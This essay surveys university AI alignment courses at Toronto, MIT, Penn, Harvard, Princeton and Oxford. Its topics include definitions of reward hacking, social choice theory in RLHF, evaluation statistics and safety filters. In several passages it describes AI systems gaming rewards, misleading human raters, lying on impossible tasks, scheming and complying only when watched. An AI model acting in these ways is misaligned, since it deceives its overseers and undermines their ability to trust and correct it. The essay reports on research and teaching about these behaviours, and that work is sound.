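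Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the condition for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". Their definition of hacking covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before further training. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy cleans each room half the time and earns an average true reward of 1.5. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1, so it has hacked its reward. A robot with the attic-and-bedroom proxy scores at least 2, so it hasn't, even though that proxy is hackable under the stricter definition once policies can be random.

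The looser definition also makes guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that a particular reward function is not hackable under this definition. Depending on which definition the instructor uses, a class could learn that safe proxies are practically impossible or that researchers have a way to make them.

### How a small error can do a lot of damage

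Neither definition explains why an error in the reward should have serious consequences. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a designer confuses a means with an end. The system can be in a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, or a goal state worth a large amount, M. It has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, then returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time for another chance.

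Suppose M is 100 and the wait averages 1,000 steps. A system that keeps heading for the goal earns 100 − 1 = 99 points every 1,002 steps, or about 0.1 per step. If the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads somewhere good, heading for the goal still earns only about 0.1 per step on the proxy, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The system therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

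Van Roy's notes include a theorem, proved in a paper by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Van Roy, that even a slight amount of this confusion in the proxy can produce the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. If the wait is short, the system would do better by pursuing the goal under either reward.

Something similar happened to a real system in a 2017 experiment. Researchers used RLHF to train a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with people choosing between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the program climbed to the top and stopped. Van Roy's explanation is that people prefer clips that end in a promising position, while the standard method assumes they care only about rewards earned during the clip. He and Marklund have proposed adding the value of the final position to each clip's score,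 so that the method can learn means and ends separately.

### Toronto's two halves

Grosse divided his winter 2024 course between idealised and actual systems. Roughly the first half covered models such as optimal planners and universal induction. An optimal planner considers every available course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward, however much calculation that takes.

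Universal induction makes predictions by considering every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. Its prediction is the weighted average of these programs' predictions. No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish.

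Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, combined universal induction with optimal planning in a model called AIXI, and teaches both as part of AI in general. The plan for his course *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence* also includes MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation that a computer can run. These models are useful in an alignment course because they don't make ordinary mistakes, so if a perfect planner with accurate predictions does something terrible, the fault must lie in its objective.

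The second half of Grosse's course was about large language models. It covered RLHF, mechanistic interpretability, resistance to attempts to obtain harmful output, scalable oversight, and ways to combine different people's preferences. Students presented and discussed papers on subjects with plenty of published work, such as robustness and interpretability. Grosse lectured on subjects whose ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers would find hard to absorb or evaluate. He warned the class that the organisation would be "very experimental".

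The University of Toronto's list of Grosse's courses includes only this one edition. Yevgeny Liokumovich's course there in autumn 2026 has a different balance. According to the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, mathematical models of agency and goals come in the last of ten teaching weeks, along with power-seeking and corrigibility. Most of the earlier weeks cover existing neural networks, including how they learn, how attackers get past their safeguards and what their internal activity represents. One course by a mathematician with his own interests doesn't prove a trend, but an instructor in 2026 can teach far more about real systems than one could even in early 2024.

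### Why not just run experiments?

Idealised models were most attractive when AI systems were too weak to show the behaviour people feared. Current systems can cheat on tasks and deceive people, so researchers can study much of this behaviour directly. According to Class Central's *Forecasting and Aligning AI*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in a Stanford seminar that well-controlled experiments on current systems can often reveal what future ones might do, and can be used to study alignment methods.

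Grosse has conceded part of the objection. In the abstract for an October 2024 Schwartz Reisman Institute talk, *On the origin of rogue AI*, he wrote that the classical arguments for catastrophe concern idealised planners that "seemingly bear little relationship" to current language models. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University raises a similar worry in his slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, where he asks whether researchers go back and forth between abstract superintelligence and today's models "a bit too easily".

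Experiments have also produced findings that the theory of perfect planners doesn't explain. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, models that hacked their rewards on some companies' real training tasks became severely misaligned more generally. A perfect planner would exploit a badly written reward, but that gives it no reason to behave worse elsewhere. The essay treats the problem as one of "misaligned personas", a concept that concerns the characters language models learn to imitate and doesn't apply to a model like AIXI.

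The best reply is that experiments work as long as people can still judge the results. Conitzer compares asking humans to guide a vastly superior AI with asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether to have dinner before going to the park, but testing the dog on such questions would reveal little about the larger decision.

There is also evidence that behaviour can change suddenly as systems improve. Skalse and colleagues cite two sets of experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Anyone who stopped watching before the collapse would have judged the proxy safe. These experiments are a good argument against extrapolating from weak systems to strong ones.

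Some theoretical results apply at any level of capability. Conitzer's slides include a theorem by Ida Mattsson and colleagues showing that an assistant that gives everyone the same advice can't be as helpful as possible to well-meaning people without also being as helpful as possible to malicious ones. For example, someone who expects a coworker to try to upset them could ask what to prepare for. The best possible answer would also give someone who wants to upset a coworker everything they need.

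These replies justify teaching some theory, but they don't justify leaving out current systems, as the Stanford course did. In *On the origin of rogue AI*, Grosse tries to connect theory to current systems. He suggests that training on huge amounts of text makes complicated behaviours easier to describe compactly, and therefore easier for later trial-and-error training to find. Those behaviours could include reward hacking, choosing actions purely for their consequences, and punishing others. If he is right, larger models should pick up such strategies more readily, which researchers can test without waiting for a superintelligence.

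## Courses that ask whose values an AI should follow

Stanford University's superintelligence course left out conflicts between people's preferences, but other instructors have made them the main subject. Even a perfect method for learning what each person wants would not resolve these conflicts. A hospital that used it to allocate the last intensive-care bed would learn that every patient wants the bed, and would still have to choose who gets it.

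AI systems increasingly take actions that affect more than one person, and Wojtowicz (2026) argues that some disagreement about how they should behave is inevitable. Alignment then becomes a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Giving everyone a personal AI would help with matters such as tone or length, but not with conflicts between users, such as when two tenants' assistants negotiate over a parking space.

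A company that uses human ratings to train a model influences whose values the model follows, even if it never considers the question, because it has to choose the raters, their instructions and the formula that combines their answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes RLHF as fitting one reward to people with different preferences, in effect constructing a "mythical" user, and examines whether a model trained for that user serves real users badly. Collecting more data would make the estimate of the mythical user more precise without reducing disagreement among real users.

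### Political theory and computing at MIT

MIT's *AI Alignment: Moral, Political and Computational Foundations* is a spring undergraduate course listed in both computer science (6.S051) and political science (17.S917). Bernardo Zacka, a political scientist, teaches it with Bailey Flanigan, who has posts in both fields. The course is open to all students, and MIT describes basic algorithms and probability as helpful but not required.

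One topic is how a bureaucracy's decisions compare with an AI's. A legislature that writes rules for housing benefit can't foresee every case, so officials have to interpret the rules. An applicant can ask an official for reasons or appeal. A model trained on past decisions might match the officials most of the time but leave the applicant with nobody to ask. Governments have long had to get large organisations to act on the public's behalf, so political theorists have studied something like the alignment problem for longer than computer scientists have.

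Students also consider what values are, how to accommodate people who hold different ones, and which measures of fairness or welfare a system should aim for. Suppose a policy raises the welfare of nine people by 2 points each and lowers that of a tenth person by 5. Total welfare rises by 13, but someone who cares most about the worst-off person may reject the policy.

The course also examines how well technical methods of asking people what they value capture their considered judgements, the views they would still hold after learning the facts and thinking about objections. The RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists several reasons for doubt: raters' preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. If raters like a flattering answer at first but regret it the next day, a company that records only their first choice will train its model to flatter.

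The assignments come from both disciplines, with problem sets, short response papers, seminar discussion and a research project. MIT's public description has no reading list, so it is hard to tell how the term is divided between political theory and algorithms. MIT students can also join MAIA's non-credit reading group.

### Penn's five units

Aaron Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* (CIS 7000) is a graduate course that Roth is teaching in autumn 2026. His research covers game theory, privacy and algorithmic fairness, and several topics in the course come from his own recent papers. The University of Pennsylvania syllabus has five units:

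| Unit | What it deals with |
|---|---|
| From feedback to social objectives | How to turn many people's preferences into one objective |
| Preference optimisation | How to train a model on comparisons, and how much users lose if the method fits them badly |
| Decision-aligned prediction | When people with different goals can rely on the same forecasts |
| Oversight and assistance | How a person can get good decisions out of a better-informed AI |
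| Institutions and competition | Whether rivalry between AI providers can protect users |

The first readings are the 2017 paper on training agents from human comparisons and the InstructGPT paper. Students then read the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 work on combining people's welfare and a 2005 paper with three short proofs of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Both sets of readings deal with how to combine many people's preferences, a problem much older than RLHF.

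### Three majorities that no reward can match

Suppose a company asks equal numbers of doctors, patients and lawyers to rank three answers that a medical chatbot might give.

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | A | B | C |
| Patients | B | C | A |
| Lawyers | C | A | B |

Doctors and lawyers prefer A to B, so A beats B by two thirds to one third. Doctors and patients prefer B to C, and patients and lawyers prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

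*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) explains that RLHF often uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn comparisons into rewards. This is the preference formula from Niekum's course, 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards for A and B. For the formula to give two thirds, exp(r_B − r_A) must be one half, so r_A must exceed r_B by ln 2, or about 0.69. Likewise, r_B must exceed r_C, and r_C must exceed r_A, by the same amount. Added together, these three gaps would require r_A to be about 2.08 greater than itself.

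The exact margins and formula don't matter. Any method that gives each answer a single score and predicts that most people prefer the higher-scoring answer would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible. Neither a larger reward model nor more raters with the same views would help.

If the raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when it gives all three answers the same reward. It then predicts an even split on every pair, even though none of the raters is indifferent.

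Uneven data can be worse. If nobody compares C with A, the model can fit the other two majorities exactly by ranking A first and C last. It then predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when in fact two thirds prefer C. Leaving out a different pair would put B or C first instead, so whoever chooses which answers to compare can determine which one ranks first, perhaps without realising it.

How often cycles occur in practice is unclear. Under some random models of preferences, they become almost certain as the numbers of raters and answers grow, but people's opinions are far from random. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* sets aside lecture time for "single-peaked" preferences, one of the cases that rule cycles out. Preferences are single-peaked if, for example, the three answers differ only in length and each rater likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. Nobody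 would then rank the middle answer last. In the medical example every answer comes last for somebody, so those rankings can't all come from one scale.

Real answers differ in more ways than length, and even one person's preferences can be circular. Suppose a rater prefers whichever of two answers is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and tact. If three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for clarity; and C, A, B for tact, she will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

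### Arrow's theorem and what it leaves open

A cleverer way of combining rankings might seem to be the solution. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-20th century that any such method has to give something up. Suppose a rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings, over three or more options, into a group ranking. Arrow's theorem says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

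- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two, whatever they think of C.
- There is no one person whose preferences always decide the group's.

Majority votes on each pair meet all three conditions, but they don't always produce a ranking, as the medical example shows. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward always produces one, but it breaks the condition about C.

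Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Between A and B alone, A wins by three votes to two and gets the higher reward. Adding equal numbers of comparisons with C gives B the highest reward, because B always beats C while A beats C only 60% of the time. The fitted model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

With balanced data like this, the rewards rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. The developer may not have intended to use any voting rule. The Stanford chapter also connects the Borda count to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

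Penn's second unit includes an alternative called a maximal lottery. Two imaginary players each choose an answer, and the raters vote between them. A maximal lottery is a mixture of answers that no rival would beat by a majority on average. For the five raters, this means always giving A. For the doctors, patients and lawyers, the game works like rock, paper, scissors, so the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Several papers on Penn's list turn this idea into training methods, some of which have a model compete against itself. A hospital might still object to a chatbot that picks at random between a cautious answer and a bold one.

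So for the same five raters, one reasonable method picks A and another picks B. A majority prefers A, but two of the five rank it last, and nobody ranks B last. Theorems can establish which conditions each method meets, but not which conditions matter most.

### How much people care

Arrow's rules use only rankings. Harsanyi also allowed for how much better one option is than another. He proved that if individuals and the group all choose consistently under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the group's objective has to be a weighted sum of the individuals' objectives. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Equal weights, which seem fair, are meaningful only if there is a way to compare one person's 10 points with another's.

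Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *Servant of Many Masters*, also on Penn's list, shows that the weights needn't stay fixed if people have different beliefs. Suppose an AI gives two people equal weight, and one thinks the chance of rain is 90% while the other thinks it is 50%. If it rained, an efficient policy would shift their weights to 64% and 36%. Both would accept this in advance, because each expects their own forecast to do better. In the long run, though, the AI might mostly serve whoever predicted best.

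A comparison doesn't directly record how much a rater cares. Suppose 60 people prefer A by 1 point and 40 prefer B by 10. If everyone always votes for what they prefer, A wins and the average benefit is 0.6 points, when B would have given 4. Researchers call the ratio of these two averages, here almost 7, the distortion.

Inconsistent choices can reduce this distortion. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the mild group picks A only 73% of the time and the other group almost always picks B. A's share falls to 44%, and B gets the higher reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* found that distortion can grow exponentially as raters' choices become more consistent. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, examines RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the rewards can be, and reaches the milder conclusion that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian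 aligner". The two results are about different versions of RLHF, so a class can usefully ask which version is closer to what companies use.

### Leaving the choice to the user

The third unit of Penn's course covers prediction, which lets an AI help people without deciding what they should want. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A farmer and a wedding planner can both use that forecast, even though they want different weather. "Omniprediction" extends the idea to a single predictor that works well for many objectives. This avoids the need to combine values when people act separately, but not when they have to share one chatbot, as the doctors, patients and lawyers do.

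People who make their own decisions also depend on what the AI tells them. The fourth unit covers this under Bayesian persuasion, along with debate, the off-switch game and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a drug suits 30% of patients, and a doctor will prescribe it if the chance that it suits the patient is at least 50%. A company that profits from sales could build an AI that recommends the drug to everyone it suits and to three in seven of the rest. The AI then recommends the drug to 60% of patients, and half of those recommendations are right, so the doctor follows them. She may know exactly how the AI works and still prescribe the drug twice as often as she should.

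Roth's last unit covers whether competition can solve this problem. The main result comes from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The abstract for the MIT CSAIL talk *Learning and Incentives in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a doctor who can consult several AI models from different providers, none of which fully shares her aims. If her aims are a weighted average of the providers' aims, in equilibrium she can do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider.

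Suppose one company wants healthy patients and more sales of the drug, while a competitor wants healthy patients and fewer sales of it. The average of their aims is healthy patients. Roughly, if the doctor were making worse decisions than she could with full information, at least one company would also be worse off and would gain by telling her more.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption about averages. If every provider earns more when doctors prescribe more, no weighted average of their aims removes the bias toward prescribing, and adding another such provider doesn't help. Roth's unit ends with "assumption audits", which seem well suited to this theorem.

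### Considered judgement or mechanism

Other courses teach parts of the same material. In Northwestern's *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment*, a seminar taught by Professor Elkind, doctoral students present recent papers on social choice and RLHF and try to extend them. In autumn 2024, Stanford's CS 329H had one lecture on social choice and another on mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when people act in their own interests. Mechanism design matters for RLHF because raters who know how their answers will count may exaggerate. Roger Grosse's 2024 class at Toronto also included social choice with language models.

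Penn's course mostly takes people's preferences as given. Its students might ask which rule to use for the medical chatbot, what the rule guarantees and how much data it needs. Given the topics at MIT, students there are more likely to ask why lawyers have a third of the votes, or whether the patients would change their minds after talking to a doctor.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports the MIT approach. It points out that inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF and DPO all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, and criticises this "preferentism". Someone who thinks a promise matters in a different way from a pleasant afternoon may have no common scale for comparing the two. The Stanford University course *How to make a moral agent* begins with a more basic question, what it means to have a value. Its first required reading, by the philosopher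 Peter Railton, argues that anyone trying to build morally aware AI should draw on how humans develop morally.

Discussion might also remove the cycle by leading the doctors, patients and lawyers to agree that the answers differ mainly in how cautious they are. Their preferences could then fit on a single scale, even if they still disagreed about how much caution is best. But people can deliberate about only a few of the millions of questions a chatbot has to answer, so someone still has to turn their considered judgements into a training objective. The theorems are useful for that step, but much less so for deciding who should take part in the discussion.

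### Can a model be made to follow any values?

Someone worried about future AI could accept all of these arguments and still say that developers first need a way to make a model follow anyone's values reliably. If they can't do that, it makes little difference whose values they choose. For example, a citizens' assembly might spend a year agreeing on how a medical AI should treat dying patients, and the AI might learn to follow the agreement only when it predicts that someone will check.

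One reply is that the two problems can't be kept apart, because developers train a model on examples or ratings that already favour some people's views. This is true of any product but less true of research, where a scientist can test a training method with a rule that nobody cares about.

Timing is a better reason to teach both problems together. Companies are already choosing how models behave towards very large numbers of people, and those choices matter even though control is imperfect. If researchers solved the control problem first, whoever owned the solution could impose their own values and would have less reason than now to consult anyone else.

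The objection also applies less to Penn than to MIT. Roth's fourth unit is partly about supervising an AI that may not share its user's aims, and Collina and colleagues assume that nobody can build a perfectly aligned model. But their theorem holds only if the models' aims differ in ways that cancel out. Companies that train their models by similar methods on similar data might all give them the same unwanted goal, and competition between the models would not remove it.

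## Courses built around today's frontier models

Researchers can test models to help find out whether those from different companies share the same unwanted goals. Some instructors build a whole course on this kind of work. Students learn how companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, then study how those models fail and how well their safeguards work.

The case for this approach is strong. People already rely on these models, so their faults do harm now. Companies will probably build the next generation by adapting this one, which makes current models the best available evidence about future ones. Students can also test what they are taught by running a current model 1,000 times and counting the failures, which nobody can do with a superintelligence.

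Boaz Barak built Harvard's course around measurement and scale. As he explained to prospective students in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), AI researchers have repeatedly found that once they can measure an objective, they can improve on it. Safety is harder to measure than most objectives because the worst case may matter more than the average and "cheating" is hard to define. His second idea is that models keep growing in computing power, ability and influence, so students should ask whether each risk and remedy would get better or worse with scale.

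That question partly answers doubts about whether a course on 2025's models can teach much about 2035's. Barak gave an example as a guest speaker at Princeton in March 2025. In deliberative alignment, developers teach a model the text of its safety rules and train it to recall and reason about them before it answers. According to the abstract on the Princeton University page, this made models harder to trick and also less likely to refuse harmless requests. Giving a model more computing time to reason about each answer made it more robust to attack, but using more computing power in its initial training had not.

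A paper on Princeton's reading list, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, puts numbers on a similar question. Leo Gao and colleagues had a language model write many answers and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. The true reward of the chosen answer roughly followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the model from its ordinary behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward rises to 1 at d = 2, then falls back to 0 at d = 4, even though the answers keep getting higher scores from the reward model. Larger reward models delayed the fall. One weakness is that the "true" reward came from another model standing in for human judges, since ratings from real people would have cost far too much.

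Another reason to teach current practice is that much of it happens inside companies, and textbooks lag behind. In notes on the first Harvard lecture, written with Siwek and Wang, Jay Chooi says he took the class partly because Barak, who also works at OpenAI, is an industry expert. The head teaching assistant argues in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that academics are well placed to find out when a method stops working.

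### Experiments in the Harvard classroom

In autumn 2025, Barak's class met on Thursdays for two and three-quarter hours. Nearly every week, a few students presented a small experiment on the lecture's topic. Barak was trying this for the first time, and partway through the term reported in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that it was working well.

The first experiment concerned emergent misalignment. Earlier that year, researchers had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Applicants to the course had already replicated a version of this result. For the first class, Barak proposed testing the reverse by training a model on answers from a model with a "good persona" and checking whether the good behaviour spread.

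The second week's experiment was a small version of the training process. According to the Harvard University schedule, students would begin a prompt with "You are" followed by one of 10,000 notable people's names. Each name had an adjustable number P, and the chance of choosing it was proportional to exp(P). The training method would raise a name's number when that name led to better results on a test. If there were only three names, all starting at 0, each would have a one-in-three chance. Raising one to 0.69 would double its weight and give it a 50% chance.

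Companies use the same basic mechanism to train language models, but they adjust billions of numbers whose meaning nobody knows. Here a student can see which names the method came to favour and check whether a name that improves the model's mathematics makes its answers worse in some other way.

Later in the term, students were to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie. Impossible tasks make dishonesty easier to measure. If a programming task has no solution, any claim to have solved it is false, so the class can count false claims without inspecting the code. Students still have to decide whether the model lied or made a mistake. Its written reasoning may help, if that reasoning reflects what led to the answer.

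### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026 and published students' notes on his blog (Barak, 2026). The notes' titles show how the first six weeks compare with the previous year's plan.

| Week | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Introduction |
| 2 | Modern LLM training | Cyber capabilities |
| 3 | Adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection, security | Modern LLM training and inference |
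| 4 | Model specifications and compliance | Recursive self-improvement and AI trajectories |
| 5 | Content policies | Economics of AI |
| 6 | Recursive self-improvement | Grading, reward hacking and alignment |

Training, recursive self-improvement and economics appear in both years, but economics moved from the ninth session to the fifth. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones taught it in 2026. The training lecture added "inference", which means running a finished model, to its title. This fits Barak's finding that the computing time a model uses to answer affects its safety.

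Recursive self-improvement is the possibility that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In their notes on the 2025 lecture, Qin, Khan and Liu describe a feedback loop in which models help to design their successors, generate training data and automate research. Much of the debate is about whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Several of the readings are by Tom Davidson, who studies this question with various co-authors. A simple version of their models depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles.

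Suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as good does twice as much of it. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

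Progress therefore accelerates only if r is above 1. This calculation assumes that researchers need only more thinking. If they also have to wait for experiments on a limited supply of chips, progress could slow even when r is 2. The first row of the 2025 plan for this session includes a different doubt, about whether AI research is "AI-complete", meaning that a system would need nearly every human intellectual skill to automate it. If so, the loop would start late, but other work could be automated at about the same time.

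The security teaching changed focus between 2025 and 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in computer security and machine learning, spoke in both years. The 2025 session covered attacks on models and ways to protect their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The title of the 2026 session, "Cyber capabilities", suggests that it mainly concerned what models can do to other systems.

Some of the 2025 lessons came from older kinds of software, including defence in depth, the practice of using several safeguards so that one failure doesn't let an attack through. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten does. A developer who multiplies the failure rates without checking for shared weaknesses could underestimate the share of successful attacks by a factor of 100.

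In 2025 reward hacking shared a session with scheming, where a model hides its aims from the people supervising it. In 2026 John Schulman, known for his work on reinforcement learning, covered it alongside grading. The two belong together because reinforcement learning requires a way to grade the model's work. If a program grades code by running ten tests, a model can earn full marks by writing code that recognises those tests. If another model does the grading, an answer can earn marks by sounding right. Better grading would reduce both problems, so the topic suits a course on measurement.

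Neither model specifications nor content policies had their own session in the first six weeks of 2026. A model specification is a developer's document setting out how its models should behave, and in 2025 a student experiment was to test how well models complied. The topic is worth keeping because Barak leaves open whether alignment means following instructions, having good values or something else, and a developer writing a specification has to choose. If a salesman asks a model to help him deceive a customer and it refuses, the model fails a test of obedience but passes a test of good values, so a class has to decide which it wants before it can grade the response.

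### Princeton's route from specification to governance

Peter Henderson's spring 2025 seminar at Princeton also covers current models, but the order of its topics has a clearer rationale. After an introduction, it spends three weeks on specification and robustness, which concern what a model should do and whether it keeps doing so when someone tries to misuse it. The next five weeks cover assurance, or how to tell whether a model meets those standards. The last two weeks before student presentations cover governance. This order makes sense because a court deciding whether a developer was careless will want to know what the developer could have specified and tested.

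Most classes began with a short lecture or a guest, followed by debates about research papers. In each debate, one student presented the paper, two defended it and two criticised it. Henderson told critics to be precise and name the missing experiment, rather than just say "The existing experiments are not compelling". The rest of the class scored the paper before and after the debate, on the scale that conference reviewers use, and then saw how the scores had changed.

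Unlike most guest lectures, this format gives students practice at finding the weak point in a result that sounds convincing. But a student assigned to defend a paper may become better at defending it than at judging it. The vote afterwards helps a little, though a change in the scores may show only who argued better.

One week of assurance was on monitoring and control, with the roboticist Jaime Fernández Fisac as the guest. His *The Safety Filter*, on the reading list, is about programs that override a system only when it is about to lose its last safe option. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A safety filter can leave the driving software alone as long as the next action keeps the car at least 40 metres from an obstacle, and brake otherwise. The filter works even if the driving software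 is a neural network that nobody can explain.

Another paper on the list applies the idea to conversations, where an attacker may lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. Engineers can calculate the stopping distance of 40 metres from physics, but conversations have no equivalent. A filter has to learn from examples which conversations are about to go wrong, and it may learn this badly, which would weaken the guarantee.

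### How much can a test show?

Princeton's week on evaluation is central to the case for these courses because it covers what can go wrong with the measurements. Some of the problems are statistical. If a model answers 80% of 200 test questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%. A rival that scores 83% on a similar test may be no better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, one of the suggested readings, recommends reporting this uncertainty. It also recommends comparing models question by question, which removes much of the noise if both tend to miss the same questions.

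Rare failures are a bigger problem for safety. A model that passes all of 1,000 independent tests could still fail about 0.3% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. At ten million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 daily failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which Henderson lists in two different weeks, describes how to predict failures at that scale from much smaller tests. The method helps only with failures that the testers thought to look for, and only if real use roughly matches the test questions.

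Some failures are also hard to define. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Javier Rando, Carlini and colleagues argue that security research on language models has lost the clear tests of earlier work on images. In that work, researchers might let an attacker change each pixel by a tiny fixed amount, then count how often the program mistook a cat for something else, and everyone could agree on the count. With a chatbot, an attacker can write anything, and people disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The older problem remained unsolved after a decade, so researchers may need a long time to learn how to measure the newer one.

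Training can also make the measurement worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings made a model better at persuading people its answers were correct without making it better at the task. Barak's rule that people can improve what they can measure held here, since the ratings rose, but anyone who tracked only the ratings would have mistaken the rise for progress on the task.

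These points weaken the case for courses on current models less than they may seem to. They all came from experiments or calculations on real systems, and a course that covered only idealised agents would have missed most of them. They are a good reason to teach evaluation as a subject with its own methods and failures, so that students don't treat a benchmark score as a fact about safety.

Measurement is less useful when Barak turns to the future. For his 2025 introduction, he had OpenAI's model o3 summarise nine scenarios for the next decade, with figures. World output falls by 30% in the catastrophe scenario and rises by 79% under a wealthy oligarchy. Barak says the figures are only illustrative, and some are inconsistent. In the catastrophe scenario, life expectancy falls by three years annually from the fourth year, which makes 21 years by the end of the decade, but o3 gives 30.

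In his essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Barak takes a different approach and looks back from an imagined failure, as engineers commonly do to find weak points in a plan. He begins with the good that AI could do, such as curing diseases and shortening the working week, and says that readers shouldn't take the date literally. Looking back this way gives no probabilities, but it also doesn't imply that anyone has measured them.

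### Law and economics beside the technical papers

A model can pass every technical test and still do harm through the way a company uses it. Henderson's governance readings include court papers from *United States v. RealPage*, in which the US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of helping landlords use one another's private data and keep rents high. If the accusation was right, the software worked as its makers and customers wanted, and more testing for malfunctions wouldn't have protected tenants from higher rents.

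Other readings concern tort law, under which people can sue for harm that others cause them. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million to halve a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. That would prevent $2.5 million of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But if the developer has only $100 million, it can't lose more than that in court, and the precaution saves it only $0.5 million on average, so it would do better financially to take the risk.

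Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also on the list, deals with this problem. Weil proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, while the company can still pay. One difficulty is that a court would have to estimate how likely the larger accident was. That estimate would rely on the evaluation methods the class studied the week before, which lawyers on each side would have good reason to dispute.

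The economics readings include *Generative AI at Work*, in which Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer support staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant, and that less experienced workers gained the most. In another paper from the same week, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson discuss the Industrial Revolution, when machines made textile production far more efficient and handloom weavers lost their livelihoods. The two papers are compatible because a tool can help a worker this year and help her employer replace her later. Which happens depends on decisions that testing the model would not reveal.

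A good argument for including law in a computer science seminar is that engineers make the records on which a legal case depends. An engineer who knows that a court may ask what the company knew, and when, has a reason to keep the results of failed tests. Still, two weeks are too few to learn tort or antitrust law, and students may learn just enough to be overconfident.

### Five days at Oxford

Fazl Barez's Oxford course covered much of this material in one week in October 2025. Each of the first four days had three hours of lectures in the morning and three hours of labs in the afternoon, and the fifth was for guest speakers. According to the University of Oxford page, lectures and guest talks were open to all Oxford students. The labs were only for students in AIMS, a doctoral training programme in autonomous systems, though Barez planned to release the materials.

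The Oxford course came to about 30 hours for the doctoral students, including breaks on the last day, and Harvard's thirteen classes came to nearly 36. The spacing of the classes matters more than this small difference in total time. A Harvard student whose experiment failed on Thursday had a week to find out why, while the Oxford class had moved on to another subject by the next morning.

Each afternoon's lab matched the morning's topic:

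| Day | Lectures | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The alignment problem | Wrong objectives and wrongly learned goals in simple grid worlds |
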